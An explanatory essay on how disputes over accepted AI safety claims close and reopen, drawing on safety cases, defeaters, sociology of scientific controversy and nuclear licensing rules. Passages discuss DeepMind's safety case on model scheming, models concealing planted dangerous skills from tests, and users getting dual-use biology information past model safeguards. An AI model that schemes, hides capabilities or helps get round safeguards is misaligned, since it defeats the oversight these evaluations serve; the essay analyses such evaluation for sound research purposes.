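# Closure and reopening of disputes over accepted AI safety claims

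## What it means to accept a safety claim and to close or reopen a dispute over it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and someone uses the results to decide that a model is safe enough to use. Later, a researcher may design a harder test, or a reader may find a gap in the company's reasoning, and the people who relied on the decision must decide whether to reconsider it. How do such disputes end? What should reopen them, who may reopen them, and what must someone show to close them again?

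A safety claim is a statement that a system, used in a stated way, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) reserves the term for published assertions likely to inform public governance, standards or procurement, but developers also act on unpublished claims, and people dispute both kinds. Acceptance is the decision, by someone with authority, to rely on such a claim, for example by releasing the model. Closure is the end of active dispute over the claim, whatever the cause. Reopening means treating an accepted claim as undecided again, so that someone must re-examine it. Acceptance and closure are separate events, and one often happens without the other. A company can release a model while outside researchers still object, and an argument can end only because everyone has moved on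 to the next model.

### A claim and the case for it

A developer sets out its reasons for a safety claim in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. That paper and another from the same year, by Clymer and colleagues, brought the idea into the discussion of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Engineers had already used safety cases for decades, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

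Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the case holds. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope includes a safety margin for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once actual improvements have used up the margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

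Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and cites the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 76 people who had only the internet, 5 completed the core sequence of tasks. Of the 77 who also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 4 did.

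The developer needs assumptions to get from that result to the claim. The users in the trial were mostly undergraduates working without human guidance, so the trial did not cover a novice with a trained accomplice. They had four hours of instruction in using the models, and a more practised user might get further. The trial used only the tools available during one summer. The researchers ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, so the trial tested what the models could do without showing what those filters would have stopped.

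### The conclusion, the argument and the permission

Someone who reopens this claim may be asking whether the risk is low (the conclusion), whether this evidence shows that the risk is low (the argument), or whether the model may stay in use (the permission). Any one of these can be in dispute while the other two remain accepted.

So few people in either group of the trial finished that the ratio of their success rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a model that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter and with one that more than doubles them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, also with wide uncertainty. A critic can fairly say that the trial supports "no serious help" less firmly than the headline figures suggest. This does not show that the risk is high, and a regulator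 could leave the model in service while someone runs a larger trial.

The conclusion can reopen by another route. Write the expected harm that the model adds in a year as

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where N is the number of novices who try to make a weapon, p₁ their chance of success with the model, p₀ their chance without it, and H the harm from one success. The trial bears only on the difference p₁ − p₀. If the developer assumed ten attempts a year and the police later find evidence of a thousand, any added harm is a hundred times what the developer reckoned with. Whether the risk is low is then an open question, although nobody has found fault with the trial or with what the developer inferred from it about the model's usefulness. The permission can stand while the regulator checks the new figure.

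Permission depends on more than the size of the risk. In safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under British regulation, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a cheap and effective filter later becomes available, the regulator has grounds to allow the model to stay in use only with the filter switched on, even though the risk estimate and the reasoning behind it have not changed.

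An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reopened only the argument for a safety claim, not the decision to use the model. The company had argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One premise was that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do it. The reviewers expected evidence for this premise but found an intuitive analogy. They also found counterexamples, including the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The update was an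 accident rather than sabotage, but it shows that a single change that passes ordinary controls can do enormous damage without stealth. The review did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers had no authority over its use. They could not establish whether Google had relied on the safety case when it released the model.

### Two ways to defeat a claim

Philosophers call a reason that overturns an argument a defeater. John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only undermine the inference from the evidence to the claim. In his example, which the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton retells in *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic*, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp undercuts the inference,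 but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for safety cases by Bloomfield and Rushby, applies the same distinction to engineering and recommends searching for defeaters as engineers search for hazards.

In the weapon example, a documented case of a novice who succeeded because of the model would rebut the claim. The wide confidence interval undercuts it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also undercuts it. The study gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models of the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. But the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices left a good deal of the models' ability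 unused. Participants in the laboratory trial may have done the same, which weakens the trial as evidence of what the models could contribute. This does not show that the claim is false, since the computer study did not include laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the problem of capability elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. Elicitation matters most for an inability claim, a safety claim that rests on the model's lack of a dangerous capability. If testers elicit badly, they may mistake their own lack of skill for the model's. A safeguard claim, by contrast, rests on measures that stop a capable model from being misused or causing harm, and a way around those measures would undermine it. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting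 information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. These are self-reports about test questions, not about a weapons project, but they are evidence against a safeguard claim and have little bearing on an inability claim.

Buhl and colleagues adopt Clymer and colleagues' list of four arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that control measures prevent it, that the model can do harm but reliably does not, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. They expected early safety cases to rely on inability, and that argument to become unavailable as models improved. If they are right, disputes will be less about what a model can do and more about whether its safeguards work.

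According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until each defeater that affects it has been either refuted or sustained, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. This rule is hard to fault as a standard for arguments, but if it also decided whether a model could stay in use, the model would have to be withdrawn whenever anyone raised a plausible doubt. For doubts that appear after release, the paper recommends a process for investigating them quickly, starting with the most significant. Dismissed doubts also need a record, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers write down why they raised or dropped each doubt and what they were assuming, so that a later reader can see when changed circumstances have made it relevant again.

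### Who has to make the case

The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and the party that carries it loses if neither side proves anything. Before release, the developer carries this burden. In Buhl and colleagues' account, a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe until there are convincing arguments that it is safe. Acceptance tends to shift the burden, because the accepted claim becomes a presumption, which people may act on until they have reason not to. *Walton’s Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) reports Walton's view that whoever accepts a presumption takes on the burden of rebutting it. A regulator that allowed the model's release because of the laboratory trial and later has misgivings will usually have to say what is wrong with the trial.

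It is less clear how much support a doubter must give for an objection. Gordon and Walton describe two theories. On the first, asking a critical question is enough to shift the burden back to the proponent, whose argument fails if the question goes unanswered. On the second, the question has no effect until the doubter supports it with further argument. They observe that some questions suit one theory and some the other, and the weapon example supports this. The developer can easily say whether the filters were on, so failing to answer would count heavily against its claim. But anyone can ask of any test whether better prompting might have changed the result, so the developer may reasonably want a ground for the question, such as the finding that models did better without their users.

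The doubter's burden is also heavier when the developer holds the evidence. DeepMind's reviewers, for example, had no description of exactly which system the safety case covered. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by the whole company of about 185,000 people.

### Ending a discussion and starting it again

Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, treats a dispute as a rule-governed discussion in which one party defends a standpoint and the other questions it. In *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, Krabbe (2007) asks how such a discussion can properly stop. The defender wins by answering every point the other side has questioned, using tests and starting points that both accepted at the outset. The victory is therefore conclusive only within that discussion. It also presupposes that both sides have had their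 say, but someone can always think of one more objection. Krabbe suggests letting the parties decide when to stop. One proposes to conclude, and incurs a small penalty if the other refuses. A concluded discussion may still start again, and Krabbe quotes the theory's founders as saying that "an argumentative dispute can in principle never be settled once and for all".

Disputes over AI models often lack the agreed starting points that this scheme requires. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Parties that have not agreed on what counts as harm will find it hard to agree that their dispute is closed.

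Walton reaches a similar position from the theory of knowledge. He holds that an inquiry can rightly accept a proposition on the evidence collected so far and that further evidence can later defeat it, which he considers normal for scientific knowledge rather than a sign that the inquiry went wrong. *Defeasibility in Judicial Opinion* (Godden and Walton, 2008) applies this idea to the courts. It describes an appeal as a discussion about the earlier discussion and lists three grounds for one in Anglo-American law: an error of process, an error of law, and new facts that nobody could reasonably have discovered at the time of the trial. The first two grounds normally require no new facts. For an AI model, the counterpart to an error of process would be a test whose graders knew which participants had AI help, and the counterpart to an error of law would be a developer measuring its results against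 the wrong threshold. Either would be a reason to re-examine an accepted claim, even without new facts about the model.

How exceptional such a second look should be depends on what a safety case is for, which researchers dispute. Feakins and colleagues object that the frontier AI literature uses safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, which then passes as safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. The criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document and name events that should prompt an update, such as a new technique for getting past safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but find it brief. Reopening a safety case is unusual if the case exists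 to support one decision, because it naturally ends with that decision, but routine if the case runs from the first design to the model's retirement.

There are four views on how these disputes should close and reopen. One is that evidence never closes a dispute by itself, and that the people and institutions involved also help close it. Defenders of finality, the legal principle that a decided matter stays decided unless special conditions hold, would reopen a claim only for strong new evidence that could change the result. Others would make every acceptance provisional, with review dates and a list of events that require another review. A fourth group would have developers release models in a limited way, pause them when problems appear, and restore them after repair, because they think this is the best way to learn.

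## The view that disputes are closed by people and institutions, not by evidence alone

Neither side can win a dispute by pointing to the truth while it is going on, because the truth is what they disagree about. People can say that the losers lost because they were wrong only after the dispute is over. The sociologist David Bloor built a research programme on this observation and asked his colleagues to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. In 1984, Pinch and Bijker extended the programme from science to technology in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*. Their example was X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which physicists reported in the early 1900s but which do not exist. A historian who follows Bloor has to explain both beliefs by who trusted which experiments and why, rather than attributing belief in X-rays to their existence and belief in N-rays to wishful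 thinking.

Pinch and Bijker conclude that there is "nothing epistemologically special" about scientific knowledge, and that sociology has to explain why some bodies of knowledge succeed and others fail. A weaker view is that evidence ends a dispute only once people agree on what it shows, and that they reach this agreement through institutions, reputations and bargaining as well as reasoning. The weaker view is much harder to refute, and it is enough reason to ask how a dispute over a safety claim really ended.

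Philosophers studied the subject with less radical aims. Between 1978 and 1982 more than thirty scholars worked on an American project about how controversies end, and *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collected the results. The cases were the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. In all of them the parties argued about facts, but ethical, economic and political interests shaped the argument.

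### How disputes end

Tom Beauchamp begins the volume's first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), by complaining that the word "closure" in ordinary English covers both an ending that settles the matter and one that does not reach the truth. He treats closure as an outcome, distinguishes five senses of it, and asks separately which processes lead to it.

*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) describes five ways a dispute can close. In sound argument closure, one side produces an argument that meets the accepted rules of evidence. In consensus closure, enough participants treat the results as sufficient, although nobody has a decisive argument. In procedural closure, a body completes steps it set beforehand for ending the dispute. The American Psychiatric Association ended its official dispute over homosexuality in roughly this way, with a vote of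 its trustees in 1973 and a ballot of its members in 1974. In natural death closure, people lose interest and turn to other problems. In negotiation closure, the parties agree on terms that each can accept.

Beauchamp stipulated the fifth sense of closure and based a policy for ending disputes on it. That sense is negotiation, if Vallverdú lists the senses in the chapter's order. Vallverdú thinks less of it than Beauchamp does and calls such a settlement an arbitrary pact, even when experts make it.

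In another chapter, Ernan McMullin classifies the endings of controversies by cause. A controversy reaches resolution when evidence and reasoning end it, and closure, in his narrow sense, when something else does, such as a new law. It is abandoned when the participants drop the subject or die. McMullin also holds that a controversy exists only while a substantial part of the scientific community sees merit on both sides. By this definition, one determined objector cannot sustain a controversy, and a dispute can end while the losing side is still publishing.

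Neither scheme has a separate category for disputes ended by a decision from the authorities. Allan Mazur, who was among the first to study technical controversies, adds this category. In his account, a public dispute over science ends when the authorities settle on a political position, whether or not scientists have resolved the scientific question. With this addition, the ways a dispute can end fall into a few simple kinds.

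| Type of ending | What ends the dispute | McMullin's term | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | An argument that meets accepted rules of evidence | Resolution | Evidence |
| Consensus | Enough participants treat the results as sufficient | Resolution or closure, depending on why they agree | Consensus |
| Procedure | A recognised body completes its prescribed steps | Usually closure | Authority |
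| Natural death | Participants lose interest, run out of means or die | Abandonment | Exhaustion |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a bargain | Closure | Part consensus, part fiat |
| Political decision (Mazur) | Someone with power declares the matter over | Closure | Fiat |

Authority and consensus are easy to confuse because authorities usually cite a consensus. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, contrast scientific committees with courts in their account of expert testimony. Scientists on a committee tend to converge on a common position, and members with extreme opinions go along with it. Courts want a definitive decision, and the lawyers on each side look for experts at the extremes. A verdict can therefore end a lawsuit without showing what most scientists think.

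Vallverdú adds a type called mimetic closure, in which one agency adopts another's finding without checking it. After the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared within 72 hours to do the same, without running any experiments of their own. Treating each country's decision as separate evidence against cyclamate would therefore count the same experiments several times.

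Vallverdú also objects to looking for a single ending to a dispute. He distinguishes four groups that take part in technical disputes: researchers, the experts who evaluate research for regulators, political decision-makers and the public. Any group or combination of groups can have its own dispute, which makes fifteen possibilities, and one dispute can end while others continue. Evaluators may agree that a model is safe enough while researchers still dispute the test and the public disputes whether anyone should run the risk.

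### Declaring a problem solved

Pinch and Bijker studied how the design of a new technology settles. At first a technology has what they call interpretative flexibility, meaning that different social groups see different things in it, and so different problems. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of their work, describes two ways the arguing stops. In rhetorical closure, someone declares that no problem remains and no more design work is needed. In closure by redefinition, people recast an unsolved problem as a different one that no longer troubles the groups concerned.

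Pinch and Bijker took their examples from the history of the bicycle. Riders of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s often fell on their heads. The makers of a lower model, the Facile, advertised it as almost absolutely safe. It was not, but the advertisement worked as rhetorical closure if enough buyers stopped thinking of safety as an open question. Their example of redefinition is the air-filled tyre. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, thought it ugly and absurd. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the sporting cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, though they had never agreed that vibration was a problem.

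Redefinition can be honest, since the tyre really was faster. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether the original problem still matters to someone. Suppose critics doubt a developer's claim that its model gives a novice no serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer replies that no novice in its tests completed every step unaided. The reply may be true and may quieten the argument, but it replaces "serious help" with "help sufficient for the whole task" and leaves the critics' question unanswered.

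### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, argued from a case in physics that experiments cannot by themselves end a dispute about physical fact. His argument opposes the view of a realist who might accept the points above about bicycles and advertising but still expect a well-run experiment to settle such a dispute.

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, with sensors that turned tiny vibrations into electrical signals. Passing trucks and the random motion of atoms also shake the cylinders, so Weber ran one in Maryland and another near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for times when both registered a signal at once. He found more of these coincidences than chance would produce.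 The result was surprising because waves strong enough to move the cylinders would have carried far more energy than astronomers thought the galaxy could supply. Other groups built detectors, and by the mid-1970s almost all of them had reported finding no waves.

Had they refuted Weber? Collins argued that the physicists faced a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress:

1. To find out whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
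2. To know whether a detector is good, they must know whether it gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if strong waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they do not.
4. Whether strong waves reach the Earth is what they built the detector to find out.

Someone who believed Weber could call any silent detector faulty, while someone who disbelieved him could call his faulty because it registered signals. This circular reasoning does not arise in most laboratory work, because people already agree on what success looks like. Collins had earlier studied scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. They had great difficulty, but could tell whether they had succeeded because a working laser burned things.

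When Collins interviewed the physicists, they disagreed about which of the rival experiments were any good. They based their judgments partly on matters outside the experiments, such as a colleague's honesty, a university's prestige, or whether someone had worked in industry. In Collins's view, people break the circle by deciding whom to trust, and in doing so they also decide which detectors are good and whether the waves are there.

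### Whether evidence ended the Weber dispute

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons, which ended the dispute. They could judge a detector without first knowing whether there were waves by calibrating it, feeding in pulses of known energy and checking whether it registered them. On such pulses, the critics' method of data analysis did better than Weber's. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method was better at picking up. Critics then analysed their own data by his method and still found nothing.

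Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could recognise, whatever they believed about gravitational waves or the galaxy's energy supply. A programming error had produced most of the coincidences in one stretch of his data. He also reported coincidences between his detector and one at the University of Rochester, but the two laboratories had used different time zones, so he had matched signals recorded more than four hours apart. His procedure was unreliable because it could produce a positive result from unrelated signals.

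Collins answered the argument from calibration by pointing out that a pulse from an electrical device is a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and someone has to judge that the two are similar enough. In agreeing to calibrate, Weber accepted that judgement and gave up much of his freedom to explain the other groups' failure to detect waves. Collins also pointed to the part played by one critic, Richard Garwin. Besides publishing a negative result, Garwin set out to discredit Weber's claim, publicised the errors, and turned scattered private doubts into a common position. Weber later proposed a new theory of why his bars were so sensitive, and claimed until his death in 2000 to have seen real signals, but few physicists paid attention.

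In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves with instruments vastly more sensitive than Weber's, and the waves were far too weak for his bars to have registered. Realists can fairly say that the physicists of the 1970s had closed the dispute correctly. But the LIGO result does not explain why they closed it when they did, since nobody had that result in 1975.

Franklin seems to be right about the reasons. The calibrations, the reanalysis and the clock error would have counted against Weber in any laboratory with ordinary standards, and Collins does not show that the physicists' social judgements could have led them to the opposite conclusion. Collins is right that people have to press the reasons and that a community has to accept the stand-in. Dascal defends a similar position in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*. He argues that scientists act on reasons, so a history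 that mentions only causes misdescribes what they did. But they use those reasons against opponents who reply unpredictably, and a logician who compares only theories and data misses how the arguments developed. A later volume by philosophers of science, also called *Scientific Controversies*, likewise uses historical case studies to argue against extreme constructionism and calls for a richer account of scientific rationality.

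The regress also threatens tests of what an AI model cannot do. When novices with a model do no better in the laboratory than novices without one, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the model may be unable to help them, or the test may be too weak to show that it can. A critic who already believes the model is capable will blame the test, while a developer who believes the opposite will take the result as confirmation. Testers can calibrate, as Weber's critics did, for example by training a model to have a dangerous skill and conceal it, then checking whether the test finds the skill. They then face Weber's question too, because a planted skill may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

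### Four explanations of the same outcome

Weber's dispute stayed mostly among physicists. When a dispute also involves the public, the professions and industry, more things could have ended it. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, whose survey Vallverdú uses as an overview of the field, distinguish four approaches to explaining controversies and apply each to two medical disputes.

One dispute is about adding fluoride to public water supplies to prevent tooth decay, a practice the US Public Health Service has backed since the early 1950s. The other began in the 1970s, when the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer or relieve its effects. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American medical centre, reported randomised trials in 1979 and 1985 that found no benefit.

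On the positivist approach, the science ended both disputes. Trials in cities with and without fluoride showed that it reduces tooth decay, and the Mayo trials showed that vitamin C does not work against cancer. The sociologist only has to explain why some people will not accept the results, perhaps because of alienation or confusion. This approach makes the sociologist dependent on whatever most scientists currently think. If they change their minds, the sociologist has to start again and explain why a different group disagrees.

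The group politics approach treats a controversy as a contest between organisations with unequal resources. Health officials and the American Dental Association had standing and connections, while opponents of fluoride had local citizens' groups and a few dissenting scientists and dentists. Pauling found allies in the health food industry and the holistic health movement, but the National Cancer Institute and cancer specialists were stronger.

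Constructivists, who follow Bloor, examine the science itself. Supporters of fluoridation held important posts in dental journals and professional bodies, and were able to disregard scientists who had criticised the methods of the early fluoride trials. The Mayo doctors designed their trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug ought to work. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, and that patients in the second had stopped taking vitamin C as soon as their tumours grew. Like Weber, he argued that the test found nothing because it was a bad test. On the constructivist account, medical institutions ended the dispute by denying Pauling a professional platform and refusing further trials, on the ground that doctors had already tested the treatment and found it ineffective.

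Analysts who take the social structural approach ask why the dentists and cancer specialists had so much power to begin with. Fluoridation let the dental profession act against tooth decay without confronting the makers of sugary food. Vitamin C is cheap, nobody can patent it, and patients can take it without a doctor, so it threatened a cancer establishment that relied on surgery, radiation and drugs.

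Martin and Richards favour combining the approaches, and the combination is more informative than any one of them. But structural explanations need evidence of more than a motive. Fluoridation would have suited the leaders of the dental profession just as well if every objection to it had been groundless, so their interest in it does not show that it decided the outcome. A symmetrical analysis, which treats both sides alike, is not neutral either. As Martin and Richards acknowledge, it does more damage to the side with more scientific authority, and in practice it helps the challengers.

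### What the manner of closure predicts

These accounts are useful even if the philosophical question remains unsettled, because people who know what ended a dispute can make a fair guess at what would restart it. New findings can undo an agreement that rests on earlier ones. A decree lasts as long as the authority behind it, and a dispute that ended because one side ran out of money or energy can resume when someone brings more. A bargain can break down when a party's interests change or when it suspects the others of breaking the terms.

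Continental drift fits the prediction about consensus. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. In the 1960s, magnetic measurements of the sea floor showed that new crust was spreading from the ocean ridges, and within a few years most of these geologists had changed their minds.

Miller notes in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* that experts sometimes hide their disagreements to promote a policy, protect their standing or attract funds. To outsiders, the resulting consensus looks the same as one based on knowledge, but new findings may not change it because findings did not produce it. Miller proposes telling the two apart by three conditions that a judge can check without being able to evaluate the science. The experts must mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence.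 Different lines of evidence, such as animal and human studies, must appear to support the same conclusion. The experts who agree must also be socially diverse, so that a shared bias is unlikely to explain their agreement.

Miller applies these conditions to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that many American families blamed for birth defects. In the lawsuits, courts relied partly on a scientific consensus that the drug was safe. Miller argues that this consensus did not meet the conditions and that the courts were wrong to defer to it. This criticism of the courts' reasoning leaves open whether the drug was safe, because a consensus can fail the conditions and still be right. There is good evidence that Bendectin was safe. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog that takes the manufacturer's side, points out that for several years roughly half of all pregnant women took the drug, and that the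 rate of birth defects did not change when it left the market. Comparisons of whole populations are usually weak evidence, but a substantial effect would be hard to miss in this one.

The vitamin C dispute was settled largely by authority, and reopening it took an institution with authority of its own. In 2004 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported that injecting vitamin C into a vein produces blood concentrations that no oral dose can match. Cameron had started his patients on injections, whereas the Mayo trials used only oral doses. The finding undercut the inference from the Mayo trials that vitamin C in any form is useless against cancer, though it did not show that Pauling was right. Pauling had complained about the trials for years with little effect, but the new objection came with measurements and from an institution that cancer specialists could not easily dismiss.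 Trials of injected vitamin C have since produced mixed results.

Decisions made by fiat can be reversed without any change in the science, as when European governments that had banned saccharin allowed it again during the sugar shortages of both world wars. Fluoridation is a more complicated case. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. The recommended level in the United States is 0.7 milligrams, and the programme did not have enough data to determine whether that level has any effect. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of fluoridation, became health secretary, and Utah and Florida banned the practice. The new finding gave opponents an argument, but it concerned higher concentrations than those the two states banned, and the change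 in who held political power probably did more to reopen the dispute. Studies, professional endorsement and official decisions had all helped to close the original dispute, so a change in any of them could help to reopen it. When a dispute has been closed in several ways, the theory can be used to list how it might reopen, but not to predict which will happen first.

Exhaustion is the hardest ending to recognise, because critics who give up fall as silent as critics who are persuaded. The sociologist Bruno Latour described closure in general as the point where one side has gathered so many allies, instruments and accepted results that dissenters lack the resources to continue. Bendectin's manufacturer was in a similar position in 1983 when it withdrew the drug, a decision Schachtman Law attributes to the cost of the lawsuits and not to the science. Thirty years later, a Canadian company with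 the means to seek approval brought the same combination of ingredients back to the American market as Diclegis. Outside critics of AI models face similar constraints, and one who lacks the resources for a review as long as that of DeepMind's scheming case may stop objecting without having changed their mind.

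## The case for finality: reopen only for new evidence that would change the result

Courts and licensing agencies exist partly to end disputes that the parties cannot end themselves. A ruling does not end a dispute if the loser can undo it by asking again, so most legal systems have some principle of finality.

Defenders of finality argue first that people rely on decisions once they are made. An electricity company borrows to build a reactor because it has permission to build, and a hospital that builds its record-keeping around an AI model relies on the developer's decision to release it. If these decisions lapsed whenever someone raised a doubt, neither could plan, and people who had done nothing wrong would be harmed.

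Reviewers are also scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, rewrote its hearing procedures in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) to make better use of its own and the parties' limited resources. An engineer who revisits a settled question at one plant has less time for an open question at another. AI has the same shortage. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took months of work on one argument about one model.

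The main reason for finality is that a losing party that cares about the outcome otherwise has no reason to stop contesting it. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court in *ICC v. Jersey City* (1944), explained that time always passes between the last of the evidence and the decision, and new facts turn up in the meantime. If each new fact entitled someone to a rehearing, an agency could hardly ever issue an order that was safe from reopening. In its proposed rule *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes how, under existing practice, an opponent could keep the record open until the agency had finished its whole review by filing one objection after another, none of them good enough for a hearing.

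The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), complains that hearings have at times turned into long litigation over issues with little effect on safety. The hearings are cheap by the industry's standards. According to Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, the NRC estimates that all sides together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases and that its latest reform will save about $13 million of this. Gayed calls these numbers modest and thinks the time saved is worth more. So in nuclear licensing, the practical case for finality is mostly that it avoids delay.

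### The American rule on reopening a closed record

Anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask the NRC for a hearing. That person must submit a contention, meaning a specific challenge of fact or law, and a licensing board decides whether to admit it. The board hears evidence on the admitted contentions and then closes the record. After that, a party that wants the board to consider anything more must file a motion that meets every criterion in *Motions to reopen* (2004), section 2.326 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

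The motion must be timely, which discourages parties from holding back evidence. The section sets no deadline in days, but boards have usually allowed 30 days from the new information for late contentions. The one exception is that the presiding officer may, but need not, consider an "exceptionally grave issue" raised late. Even then, the party must meet the other criteria.

The motion must also address a significant safety or environmental issue. An error in the file that affects neither safety nor the environment, such as a wrong date in an inspection log, does not qualify.

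The party must then demonstrate that "a materially different result would be or would have been likely" if the board had considered the evidence at the start. This is a test of materiality. Evidence is generally material if it could change the decision, but the NRC's test is stricter because the change must be likely. If "likely" means more probable than not, evidence with a 30% chance of reversing the decision fails, whether the accident in question would injure one worker or force a city to evacuate.

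Finally, the party must support the motion with affidavits from people who know the facts or from experts in the relevant discipline. The affidavits must give the factual or technical basis for the motion and explain separately how it meets each criterion, so a lawyer's argument alone is not enough. A party that relies on a confidential informant must identify the source to the presiding officer and ask for a protective order. If the motion raises an issue not previously contested, the party must also meet the tests for late contentions by showing that the information was not available earlier, that it differs materially from the information that was available, and that the party filed promptly after obtaining it.

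### Oyster Creek

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the use of these criteria in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). In 2005 the owner of Oyster Creek, the country's oldest operating commercial nuclear plant, applied to run it for another twenty years. Local and environmental groups were worried about the drywell shell, which water had corroded in the 1980s. The shell is a steel structure that encloses the reactor vessel and has to withstand the pressure if a cooling pipe breaks.

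The groups did fairly well while the record was open. They objected that the application included no regular ultrasonic measurements of the shell's thickness. Within seven months the owner, by then part of Exelon, had committed to take them in the corroded region. The board then let the groups argue that the measurements would be too infrequent. It heard witnesses from all sides and rejected the argument in December 2007.

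The groups did worse with objections they raised late. In February 2006 they challenged the monitoring of a lower part of the shell. The board replied that the information was not new, because a staff report had discussed the matter in 2005. It also ruled that the groups could not rely on Exelon's later promise of extra measurements there. If the improved programme was inadequate, the original one must have been worse, and they could have challenged it at the start. The logic is sound, but it disadvantages a group that finds the right expert after the sixty-day filing period.

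The first motion to reopen concerned metal fatigue. After the hearing, NRC staff reported that the Green's function method, a simplified calculation, might underestimate fatigue if applied incorrectly. Many plants used it to calculate a component's cumulative usage factor, which measures accumulated fatigue against a limit of 1.0. The staff thought the safety significance was low but advised plants to check their results with a fuller analysis. The groups asked the board to reopen the record, arguing that Exelon's predictions for certain nozzles were deficient and that Exelon needed to do the fuller analysis.

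Their expert wrote that he expected the method to have underestimated fatigue at Oyster Creek. The board called this speculation and added that a faulty calculation at another plant, Vermont Yankee, did not show a fault at this one. Exelon had done the fuller analysis and reported that its figures were correct. On review, the NRC agreed with the board and said the groups had no evidence that a more cautious method would push the factor above 1.0. The Third Circuit upheld the refusal, saying that courts should defer to the agency on such technical questions.

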